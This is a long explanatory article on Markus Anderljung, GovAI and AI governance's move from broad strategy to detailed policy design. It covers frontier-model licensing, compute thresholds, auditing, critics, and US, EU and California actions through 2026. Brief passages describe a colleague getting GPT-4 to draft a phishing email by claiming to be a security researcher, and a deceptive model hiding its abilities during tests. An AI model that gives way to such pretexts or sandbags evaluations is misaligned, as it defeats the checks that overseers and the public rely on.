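# Markus Anderljung on the move in AI governance from broad strategy to policy design

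## What Anderljung said had changed in AI governance work

Markus Anderljung is Director of Policy and Research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank with offices in Washington, DC and London. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use AI, as well as the study of them. In July 2023, Anderljung said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that work in the field was changing. He said researchers used to ask which of all the things governments and companies could conceivably do about advanced AI would be useful. Increasingly, he said, they start with a measure that somebody already wants to adopt and try to make it a good one.

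Anderljung studied the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge. He was GovAI's deputy director before he led its policy team, and he spent much of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on how Britain should regulate AI. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* page also lists him as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

GovAI says it began at Yale University in 2016, with the political scientist Allan Dafoe as founding director, and became an Oxford centre in 2018. There it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study big questions about the future of civilisation. Sandberg (2024), in FHI's closing report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the start of the Oxford programme a year earlier, in 2017. GovAI left the university in 2021 and became an independent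 nonprofit.

### Macrostrategy, policy design and the work in between

The Oxford connection matters because FHI specialised in macrostrategy, which is research on which large-scale outcomes matter most for the long-run future and what broad courses of action lead to them. Sandberg quotes Bostrom's definition, which is about "how long-term outcomes for humanity may be connected to present-day actions".

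A paper that Bostrom published in 2003, before FHI existed, illustrates this kind of reasoning. The universe holds enormous resources that a spreading civilisation could turn into something valuable, so a utilitarian might conclude that humanity should expand as fast as it can. But extinction would forfeit that whole future, while delay would lose comparatively little of it, so the same premises favour care over speed. FHI called a point that overturns a plan like this a "crucial consideration", and Sandberg compares it to realising that you have been holding a map upside down. Much of the institute's macrostrategy work consisted of looking for more of them. FHI's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page lists population ethics and the Fermi paradox (why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations) among its topics, along with superintelligent AI.

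Policy design is more concrete than broad strategy. It means working out a specific measure in enough detail for someone to adopt it, including whom it covers, what it requires, who checks compliance and what happens when someone breaks the rules.

Sam Clarke's 2022 overview, *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, covers the part of the field concerned with AI's very long-term effects and places its work on a spectrum from strategy research to carrying out policy. Strategy researchers, at the foundational end, look for high-level goals worth pursuing. They might estimate how much computation the human brain performs, for instance, because the answer bears on when AI could transform society. If that date is near, slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising. Tactics researchers take a goal and look for a plan to reach it, such as practices that would let AI developers make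 claims about their own systems that outsiders can verify. Policy developers turn the plan into a recommendation an official can act on, down to the precise request and its wording. Advocates then work out who should make the request, to whom and when, and civil servants or company staff carry it out.

Clarke took the applied end seriously because a single loophole can make a regulation useless. Clarke also cautioned that work doesn't always move along the spectrum in one direction, since proposals often have to be redrafted after advocates learn more in meetings. A strategy question can also be quite narrow, such as how the performance of large language models changes with their size.

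Very few people did all this work. Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term.

### What the field did before

Dafoe's writing from the Oxford years shows where one of the field's founders thought the effort should go. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of his slides, split the subject into four parts: the technical landscape, politics, ideal governance (the values and institutions to aim for) and policy, which he defined as the "translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions". His example of policy was the windfall clause, under which AI companies would share with humanity any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. Clarke later classed the same idea as tactics. The clause is concrete enough to have a legal analysis behind it, but it works back from a distant contingency,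 and no minister was dealing with it at the time.

Dafoe's 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute is more explicit about priorities. He described three ways to picture advanced AI. In the first, there are a few superintelligent agents far beyond any human. In the second, there is an ecology of systems, some like agents and some more like services or corporations. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which could upset labour markets, surveillance and the military balance without any system being especially clever. If the danger lies with superintelligence that arrives soon and fast, it makes sense to concentrate on the handful of groups likely to build it, but if it lies in the slower transformation of society, both the risk and the chances to reduce it are spread widely. Dafoe gave weight to all three and wanted a broad portfolio of research.

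Dafoe was also sceptical of detailed plans. He thought any blueprint for the international control of AI drafted many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", and gave nuclear weapons as a comparison. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee an arms race, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, the details of the new United Nations and the temperaments of a few officials, none of which Wells could have foreseen. Dafoe therefore estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research came from the trained people, expertise, credibility and contacts it produced, rather than from its answers. He wanted the field to be ready to write a plan when one was needed. Anderljung was among those he thanked for comments.

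Some people did do applied work. Clarke's examples of policy development include several organisations' comments on the EU's draft AI Act and a call to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That call came from *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on British resilience to extreme risks that Anderljung co-wrote with many others.

### The claim of July 2023

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Anderljung for 80,000 Hours, raised the old complaint that plenty of people agreed AI posed an existential threat, but there seemed to be no "shovel-ready policy agenda" that anyone was confident in. Anderljung answered that this was much less true than it had been, and gave three reasons.

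More people had made it their job to work out what governments and AI companies should do. It had also become clearer what to regulate. If capability grows with the computing power used to build a model, as research on scaling suggests, then the systems to watch are those that need enormous resources, which only a handful of organisations can build, using methods that outsiders roughly understand. Rodriguez described this as being able to point and say "That. We want to regulate that." Anderljung agreed, and added that he could be wrong about a lot of this, but would be surprised if the most capable systems didn't need a great deal of computing power.

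His remaining reason was that governments and companies had begun to act. He said AI governance researchers increasingly ask "What's a good version of X?", where X is something a government or other actor wants to do. He contrasted this with surveying every possibility in the world and asking "What would be a useful thing to do?" He thought the narrower question made progress a lot easier.

Of these reasons, only the arrival of real measures explains why the question itself changed, since researchers could not improve the EU's AI Act until there was a draft of it. Extra researchers would have sped up work on strategy as much as work on policy, and a clear target makes regulation feasible without making anyone want it.

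Anderljung does not use the word "macrostrategy" for what the field was moving away from. Others use the term loosely. 80,000 Hours, in a later career guide called *Macrostrategy research*, uses it for work "several steps away from ideas that are immediately policy-relevant", but notes that the field has no agreed name for such work. The term only partly fits Anderljung's remark, because "What would be a useful thing to do?" is already a question about action and is closer to Clarke's tactics research than to the Fermi paradox.

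Anderljung said "more and more", which is a claim about proportions, and he did not say that the large questions had been answered. When the interviewer asked at the start what he was working on, he said he was trying to figure out what impact AI would have, up to human level and beyond, and then what to do about it. Some of his team's advice was high-level, about which broad kinds of action made sense, and some was of the form "you're planning on doing X? Maybe you should do X Prime".

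Towards the end of the conversation, Anderljung said it felt like "go time". He would gladly have traded an hour from two years earlier for an hour now, because so much of the earlier work had been preparation. Dafoe had called for that kind of preparation in his essay, so Anderljung can be read as reporting that the moment Dafoe was waiting for had come.

### The policy team of August 2022

The shift toward policy design had begun by August 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when GovAI announced a policy team under Anderljung. Jonas Schuett would work on corporate governance and Lennart Heim on compute (computing power). In the announcement, GovAI said there was too little rigorous work on what influential actors should do "in the next few years". The main audience was the governments of the US, the UK and the EU, along with the AI companies.

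The team bet on three areas. On compute, it would ask whether controlling computing power was a useful way for governments to govern AI, and how they could do it. On corporate governance, it would ask how the leading companies should manage risk, what their boards should oversee and how to design an ethics board. On regulation, it would ask which current rules would do the most to address the risks of much more advanced systems, and whether those rules should apply to foundation models, the large general models that other products run on.

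Several of its methods still worked from the top down. One, which the announcement called "back-chaining", was to start from a desirable outcome, such as effective international treaties on AI, and reason backwards to a recommendation that someone could adopt now. Another was to imagine a particular event, such as an American investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, and ask how to prepare for it today. But its methods also included judging existing recommendations, such as more high-skilled immigration to the US and UK, and advising on the design of the National AI Research Resource, a planned American scheme to give researchers access to computing power and data.

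The last two are clearly versions of the question "What's a good version of X?" Back-chaining instead starts with an outcome and looks for a measure that would achieve it. The 2022 team's work therefore fell somewhere between the field Dafoe described and the one Anderljung described a year later. The two approaches also depend on each other. Someone who improves a bill without a view of what it should ultimately achieve can't tell whether their changes make it better or only tidier.

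### One problem at three levels

One strategic question is whether the main danger from AI comes from a few leading models. Anderljung expected a small number of systems to pose much of the risk, though he acknowledged that this "might turn out to be wrong". In 2023 he and 25 co-authors published a paper on regulating such systems, which they called frontier models, meaning broadly capable models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. Someone who held Dafoe's view of AI as a general-purpose technology would worry more about how millions of people and firms use ordinary systems, and would see less point in the work described next.

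The 2022 announcement offers an intermediate goal, one between a broad strategy and a specific measure: the most powerful models should receive "external scrutiny by experts without causing diffusion of capabilities". The condition about diffusion is there because an outsider who can examine a model thoroughly may be able to copy it, or may let it leak, and nobody can recall the copies once they have spread.

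People could endorse the goal at this point and still not know what to put in a law. Policymakers have to decide who inspects. A government body has authority but may lack the skill, and a private auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. They also have to decide how much access inspectors get. Inspectors who can only type questions into a finished product will miss things they could find with the model's internal files or the company's own test results, but more access makes a leak more likely. An inspection before release allows the government to stop a dangerous model, but users often discover new abilities afterwards. Anderljung's example was that people took a while to notice that models solve many more problems when told to reason step by step. He therefore wanted monitoring to continue after release. Finally, policymakers have to choose a penalty, which might be a fine,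 a delay or, under the licensing scheme he favoured, the loss of permission to release the model.

These choices are policy design, and bad ones can defeat the goal. A law could require outside inspection of every frontier model and achieve nothing if the inspectors see only what the company decides to show them or if a bad report has no consequences. GovAI has since worked a good deal on such design questions. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes research on how independent parties could check whether AI companies keep to their own safety commitments, and on how outsiders should report the flaws they find.

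The levels are less separate than the example suggests. In the policy team's compute bet, the first question, whether computing power is "a particularly useful governance node for AI", belongs to strategy, but the next, how to use it, quickly becomes one of design. Anderljung's interview gives an example of this overlap. He wanted a way to identify frontier models before anyone had built them, when there was nothing yet to test. The paper suggested using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and starting at 10^26 operations, more than most models of the time had used. That threshold is a very detailed piece of policy design, but it works only as well as the assumption behind it about where dangerous abilities come from.

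GovAI's later work also often combines strategy with policy design. Its researchers forecast how many models will exceed various levels of training compute through 2028, to help governments that regulate by such thresholds. Clarke would have classed this forecasting as strategy, but here it helps officials estimate how many companies a rule will cover. GovAI also lists a study of inference scaling, in which a developer gets better results by using more computation each time the model answers instead of during training. If much of a model's ability comes from inference scaling, a threshold based only on training compute will miss some of the models it was meant to cover, and whoever is drafting the rule will have to reconsider what makes a model dangerous.

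## The regulatory design he proposed, and the objections to it

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) sets out the regime that Anderljung, in his 80,000 Hours interview, called his main request of governments. Many of the AI rules that governments had adopted or were drafting at the time applied to the use of AI in settings such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and his co-authors thought such rules would miss some of the worst risks from frontier models, so they wanted regulation to start while a company is still developing the model.

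### Why regulation would start before release

Their argument begins with the fact that developers don't know in advance everything a model will be able to do. Language models improve fairly steadily at predicting text as companies train them with more computation, but particular skills, such as multiplying three-digit numbers, can appear abruptly. Some researchers think these jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly right answer makes gradual improvement look sudden. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Users also extend what a model can do after its release by training it further on their own data or connecting it to other software.

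Safeguards are unreliable too. Anderljung described how a colleague got GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to draft an email meant to trick a particular politician into clicking a link. He did it by telling the model that he was a cybersecurity researcher studying such attacks. Real researchers make requests like this, so the wording alone can't be used to identify malicious ones.

Finally, models can spread beyond their developers' control. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023, Meta offered approved researchers the weights, or numbers, that make up its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted them on public websites. Thieves could also steal a model before its developer released it.

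Anderljung worried most about these problems occurring together. A company trains a model, adds safeguards and releases it, and someone discovers a dangerous ability only after copies have spread widely. Rules for hospitals or banks won't help much, because they don't reach the criminals and hostile governments most likely to misuse the copies.

This reasoning is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it or change its safeguards when a problem appears. The case for acting before release then depends more on the risk that someone steals the weights, and on how much harm could happen before the company reacts.

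### Standards, visibility and licences

The most ordinary of the regime's three parts is a process for writing standards. Laws tend to use vague words, which technical bodies then make specific. Anderljung's example was the EU draft AI Act's requirement that training data be "sufficiently representative", which means little until someone decides what is sufficient for a given product. In 2023 there were hardly any standards specific to frontier models, and the tests those standards would need were at an early stage.

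The co-authors also wanted regulatory visibility, meaning that some part of government should know what frontier developers are building and what risks it carries. Companies could report voluntarily or under a legal duty, auditors could inspect them, and the law could protect employees who disclose safety problems. The information would need protection, because government records of how the best models work would be a target for theft.

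The hardest part is making companies comply. Anderljung and colleagues expected voluntary certification to help but not to be enough. One alternative is a supervisory authority that can investigate and fine companies, which is how most industries are regulated. But a fine comes after the breach, which may be too late if the breach is the release of a dangerous model. Licensing would require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

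Anderljung preferred a scheme with licences at several levels. A company would need one licence to be a frontier developer and another to release each frontier model. He was less certain about requiring one for each new training run, but probably would. He compared the process to an aircraft maker applying to the US aviation regulator, which reads the company's documents and can send its own staff to check them. He estimated that developers were releasing fewer than a dozen such systems a year, so the regulator would have few applications to consider.

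The paper gives reasons for regulating development as well as release. Companies use models internally and test them with outside workers long before a public launch, and some models may never go on sale. Regulating development also has precedents. American law requires a special certificate to test experimental aircraft, and people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

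The paper is more cautious about licensing than Anderljung was. The co-authors wrote that licensing is justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and that requiring licenses for 2023's models could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that he felt "pretty confident" the regime would be good, and that other authors were less certain.

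Licensing also depends on how well the regulator can find people who train models without a licence. Anderljung suggested that companies renting out computing power should check their largest customers, and that businesses should report which models their products run on. Both checks are easier if a dangerous model needs enough computing power to attract notice.

### What a licensed developer would have to do

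Before release, a developer would assess what dangerous things the model can do and how reliably people can control it. Failing to make a model do something doesn't prove that it can't. Anderljung compared this kind of testing to Karl Popper's account of science, in which a theory earns trust by surviving serious attempts to refute it. A deceptive model might also hide its abilities during a test, which would leave evaluators in "a very tough spot".

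Outside experts would then scrutinise the assessment. They would need skill, time, money and enough access to test the model under realistic conditions, since a shallow audit can give false assurance. OpenAI had about 50 outside testers work on GPT-4 for six months. Anderljung thought this "pretty good", but woefully inadequate for more capable systems and probably for GPT-4 as well.

The results would have to determine what the company does next. Anderljung and colleagues gave an example of how this could work:

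| What the assessment finds | What the developer may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Release the model with no extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Release it with close monitoring, perhaps for a year, and keep the weights from high-risk parties | An assistant that can summarise large amounts of biology research but has no new insights |
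| Severe risks, but some safe uses | Release it with safeguards, such as identity checks on users | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably contain | Keep it unreleased and secure, and consider deleting it | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

The last requirement is monitoring. The developer would regularly repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months. It would also have to be able to withdraw the model at short notice, so in practice it couldn't publish the weights until the model appeared safe enough.

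### Testing the 10^26 threshold

The co-authors offered the threshold of 10^26 operations as an example, not a firm recommendation. They estimated that a training run that large would cost about $100 million or more in computing power. Developers can work out before training whether they will exceed such a threshold, and those with enough money to do so can probably afford to comply with the rules. The co-authors also suggested exempting everything below the threshold at first, so that small companies and universities would know the rules didn't apply to them.

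By December 2026 that exemption would have covered many models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, replying on the forum LessWrong to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that this is consistent with Anthropic's top models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, having used more. The threshold may therefore still catch the largest models, but it no longer separates frontier models from the rest.

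The main cause, which the 2023 paper anticipated, is that better methods get more out of the same computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this happens in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Then they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much ability comes from computation alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods. Their central estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year.

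Over three years, that is a factor of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. A result that would have taken 10^26 operations in 2023 would therefore take about 5 × 10^23 in 2026 (10^26 ÷ 216).

This figure is very uncertain. The estimates from Ho and colleagues ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, and they noted that the rate may depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help a great deal in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. A developer limited to 5 × 10^23 operations might therefore not get the full benefit of methods that suit the frontier companies. But the threshold has a problem even on a much lower estimate. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same result would take about 1.3 × 10^25 operations after three years, an eighth of the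 original amount.

Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, as a remedy, lowering the threshold by a formula as models improve on standard tests, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. But if the threshold fell sixfold a year, it would soon lose its main attraction, which was that the regulator had to deal with only a handful of rich firms. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 5 × 10^23 cost about $500,000 at the same price per operation. A threshold that low would also cover many universities and small companies.

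Whether the threshold has to fall that far depends on the danger. Anderljung distinguished between dangers that depend on a model's absolute ability and those that depend on its ability relative to other models. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter much that better models exist elsewhere. In other cases, such as some cyberattacks, people may be able to use the best models to defend themselves against older ones, and then regulators can let older abilities spread. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations doesn't account for this difference.

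According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported a Californian AI bill, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. He also wanted rules to take account of what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. If progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of it.

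### Regulating developers instead of models

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead to regulate large AI developers rather than individual models. The rules would apply to a company based on something like its total spending on AI research and development. A company that spends billions would stay covered however efficiently it trains any one model, and the rules could also cover its security, internal use of AI and general conduct.

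Anderljung's scheme already regulated companies in part, since he wanted to license developers as well as their releases. But a company would need the licence because it builds frontier models, so somebody would still have to define those. A test based on a company's spending avoids that problem and is easier to apply. However, it would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, which becomes more likely as training costs fall. It also can't show whether a particular model is safe to release, so a regulator would still have to assess each model.

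### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry shapes regulation in its own interest. Frontier AI is especially exposed to it, because many of the people who best understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. A regulator would have to ask those people for advice or hire them, and they might favour rules that their companies can meet easily and competitors can't. Of the paper's six lead authors, one worked at Google DeepMind and two at OpenAI. The co-authors listed regulatory capture among the risks of their proposal.

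Anderljung thought the worry somewhat overblown. All regulation creates some barriers to competition, he said, and the test is whether the industry shapes the rules so much in its own favor that society would be better off without them. He gave the example of American boards that set electricity prices. Many of their members came from the industry, but people noticed, and the boards were changed or dissolved. He also recommended involving outsiders in rule-making and making people wait before they move between a regulator and a company it oversees.

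The electricity example is less reassuring than he suggested. Customers see the price of electricity on every bill, but very few people could tell if a regulator had accepted a weak test for dangerous abilities. Anderljung also argued that some company leaders sincerely wanted regulation because they feared what they were building. Even if they did, sincere people can still write rules that suit their employer.

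He considered spreading power more widely, either by giving more of the work to regulators of particular industries or by letting people sue developers for harm. A whole court system is harder to capture than one agency. He thought liability was important but far from sufficient, which fits his view that some harms can't be undone.

### Rules fixed too early

Another objection is that governments would write the wrong requirements into law and then find them hard to change. Anderljung took this seriously. In 2023, a regulator could have told developers to think of dangerous things their model might do and test for them as best they could, though this would have left room for poor tests. He thought the regulator might be able to specify the tests a year or so later.

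Anderljung said he would put the regime in place that day if he could. But if he were guaranteed a choice between starting then and starting a year later, he said, "Maybe I would say a year from now, but I'm not confident." This suggests that his urgency came partly from fear that the political opportunity would pass.

The usual way to keep rules current is to put general aims in the law and leave the details to regulators and standards bodies, who can revise them. Anderljung and four co-authors developed this idea in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which compares broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, with specific rules, such as a duty to run a named test. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer what companies must do, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date sooner than principles, which leave more to judgement. *From Principles to Rules* recommends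 starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

Starting with principles handles the timing problem better than the 2023 paper's approach did, because a government can act before it knows which tests to require. But it requires more skilled regulators from the start, because someone in government has to judge whether a company's own interpretation of "safe" is good enough. A regulator who lacks the expertise will probably rely on the company's view, which makes regulatory capture more likely unless governments also hire well.

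### Infeasibility and concentrated power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They said that as training gets cheaper, a government can't keep powerful models out of the wrong hands for long, and should instead prepare society to withstand misuse.

Anderljung accepted much of the premise. He expected computing power to keep getting cheaper, a given model to need less and less of it, and some people to evade the rules. He argued that licensing would give society time to prepare. He compared frontier developers to people walking at the front of a crowd through a minefield. They should find and mark the mines, and society should then disarm them before everyone else arrives. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences before many people have models that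 can design them.

The disagreement is largely about how long the delay would last and whether anyone would use it well. Rapid efficiency gains shorten the delay. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how the models are used and protect against misuse, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted.

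Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom the co-authors thanked for feedback, objected to the scheme in an essay published the same month as the paper. He argued that if AI really is so powerful, even a scheme that worked would restrict it to a few companies and governments, giving them enormous power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate how people use AI.

The paper concedes that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse control over AI. It suggests that governments help smaller firms with compliance costs, act against abuses of market power and support wide access to low-risk systems. These measures would help competition in ordinary products, but they don't answer Howard's main point, because the most powerful models would still belong to a few organisations under the scheme.

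In an essay on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, Neel Guha and colleagues warned that the more concrete a proposal for AI regulation becomes, the more it exposes conflicts between its goals. Strict licensing, for example, keeps dangerous models from spreading by leaving them with a few companies, so loosening it to share out power also spreads the danger.

### Private auditors

The 2023 paper proposes outside scrutiny but doesn't settle who should provide it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper that Anderljung co-wrote, concentrates on private auditors, who would use secure access to a company's confidential information to check its claims about safety and security. This could ease the shortage of expertise in government, since the auditors could employ specialists and work with several companies. But companies control access to that information unless a law requires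 them to share it.

A recent voluntary arrangement would give outside evaluators much more access than the testers of GPT-4 had. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of a similar arrangement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

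The worry about spreading capabilities is legitimate, and GovAI's policy team shared it in 2022. But because METR has to leave details out, readers must take much of its reasoning on trust. The 2023 design let outside assessors send their results to a regulator instead of publishing them, so officials with a legal right to the full report could read the omitted details.

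## Who disputes the shift, and how its premises have fared

Few people have answered Anderljung's remark directly. Most of the critics discussed here were arguing about something else, such as whether a law was premature or whether donors should pay for research or lobbying. They contest one of his assumptions or a particular policy. Their arguments still bear on the remark, because he was also recommending something. He thought that asking "What's a good version of X?" made progress a lot easier, which is a reason to work on that question only if three things are true:

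1. People know which systems and companies to regulate.
2. Governments and companies are making decisions that detailed advice can improve.
3. The improvements are good on most views of the long run.

Anderljung never set the argument out like this. The last premise comes from a 2022 interview in which he noted that people disagree widely about how likely human-level AI is. That makes it hard to push through a measure that helps only if very powerful systems arrive within 20 years. He advised looking for measures that make sense "from multiple perspectives, sort of robust to worldviews". For example, someone trying to influence an AI company could pick a problem that its products already cause and solve it in a way that also prepares the company for more advanced systems, so that more people would want to help.

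It has been easier to name the companies to regulate than to define the models. The threshold of 10^26 training operations no longer distinguishes frontier models, but American officials haven't needed it to decide whom to deal with. In June 2026 they restricted two Anthropic models by name, and in September six companies signed a safety accord with the White House. A general law still requires a definition, however. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

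### What governments did from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The requirement gave the government some of the visibility Anderljung had asked for, and it used the threshold his paper had suggested three months earlier. But it rested on an executive order alone, which President Donald Trump revoked on returning to office in January 2025.

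The EU's rules have lasted longer. The AI Act sets out broad duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts, including Anderljung, drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It asks developers of the riskiest models to write a safety framework, assess each model before release and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The code is about the closest real example of asking "What's a good version of X?", since legislators had already decided to impose duties and needed someone to work out what they meant.

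In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts what to do instead. They recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, contains all three. Much is still undecided, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the US and abroad. New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

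The federal government has acted more forcefully and with less preparation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own staff, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It said the order gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with officials on future releases, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials were thus deciding who could use new models, with no published standard for those decisions.

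Congress has not supplied one. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The accord that the six companies signed that month covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

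By early December there were three serious bills, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release, much as Anderljung wanted in 2023.

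On this record, the premise that detailed advice can improve decisions holds well for the EU and California but less well for the US federal government, where officials have made large decisions quickly and most of the detailed proposals have not been adopted.

### Whether it is too early

Dean Ball, who spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan, thinks most proposals for regulating AI have been premature. "Regulation invites path dependency", he told 80,000 Hours in 2025, meaning that early rules push a technology down one path and are then hard to undo. His example was open models, whose weights anyone can download. They might keep AI companies from becoming too powerful, in which case a law that discouraged them would do lasting damage, or they might turn out to be terrible. Ball said he didn't know which, and didn't think anyone else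 knew enough yet to take big steps.

Ball also gave a technical example. Developers want models that can learn new skills on the job. They might do this by letting a model process far more text at once, which would leave the problem of governing it much the same. Or they might let the model keep changing its own weights as it works, so the system a regulator tested in March would be different by June. Ball didn't want to write laws that assume either approach. He made an exception for well-defined threats, such as quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and thought parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity were similar.

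Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that if governments wait until a danger is clear, they may not have time to build the institutions to deal with it. Governments that start early can also see how a rule works and revise it. And there may never be a time when the technology is stable.

A defender of policy design can add that the details of bills affected Ball's own positions. He opposed SB 1047, partly because its liability provisions seemed premature, and came closer to supporting it as it was amended. About a month after the last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball concluded from its abilities that serious risks might be nearer than he had thought, and he went on to support SB 53. So he wasn't asking governments to do nothing, and because people had kept working on the design, he had a more modest bill to support when he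 decided the time had come.

Ball also said that little was lost by waiting, since no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. That's true, but it is weak evidence, because even if the chance of such a catastrophe that year had been one in twenty, it most likely would not have happened.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, share Ball's worry about rigid early rules but want governments to prepare more actively. They argue that AI as disruptive as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict what it will be able to do, and that its military uses will force governments to oversee it somehow. They also think it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. They therefore argue that governments should avoid overregulating now but prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear.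 "Radical" refers to the proposed budget, which would be almost unlimited and cover even measures with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, because the stakes are so high.

They object to licensing that requires a company to prove a system is safe before developing it. They think governments are bad at predicting technology, and cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

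Much of Winter and Bullock's programme is policy design as Anderljung describes it. Someone has to decide what information companies must hand over, who may see it and what would trigger the use of a reserve power. His 2023 call for regulatory visibility would fit into their plan almost unchanged. The remaining disagreement is over whether a regulator should start out with the power to refuse a release. Winter and Bullock would withhold that power until the danger is clearer. But regulators learn the job partly by doing it, and officials who have never decided a real application may decide badly when it matters.

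The order of June 2026, which came less than two months after Winter and Bullock's essay, supports both sides. They had warned that an unprepared government might regulate incompetently. If Anthropic's account is right, officials used export controls, which are meant to keep goods from foreigners, and cut off American customers as well. Better preparation would have helped, but so would a licensing law that set out in advance the requirements its model had to meet.

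### Whether the field knows what it is aiming for

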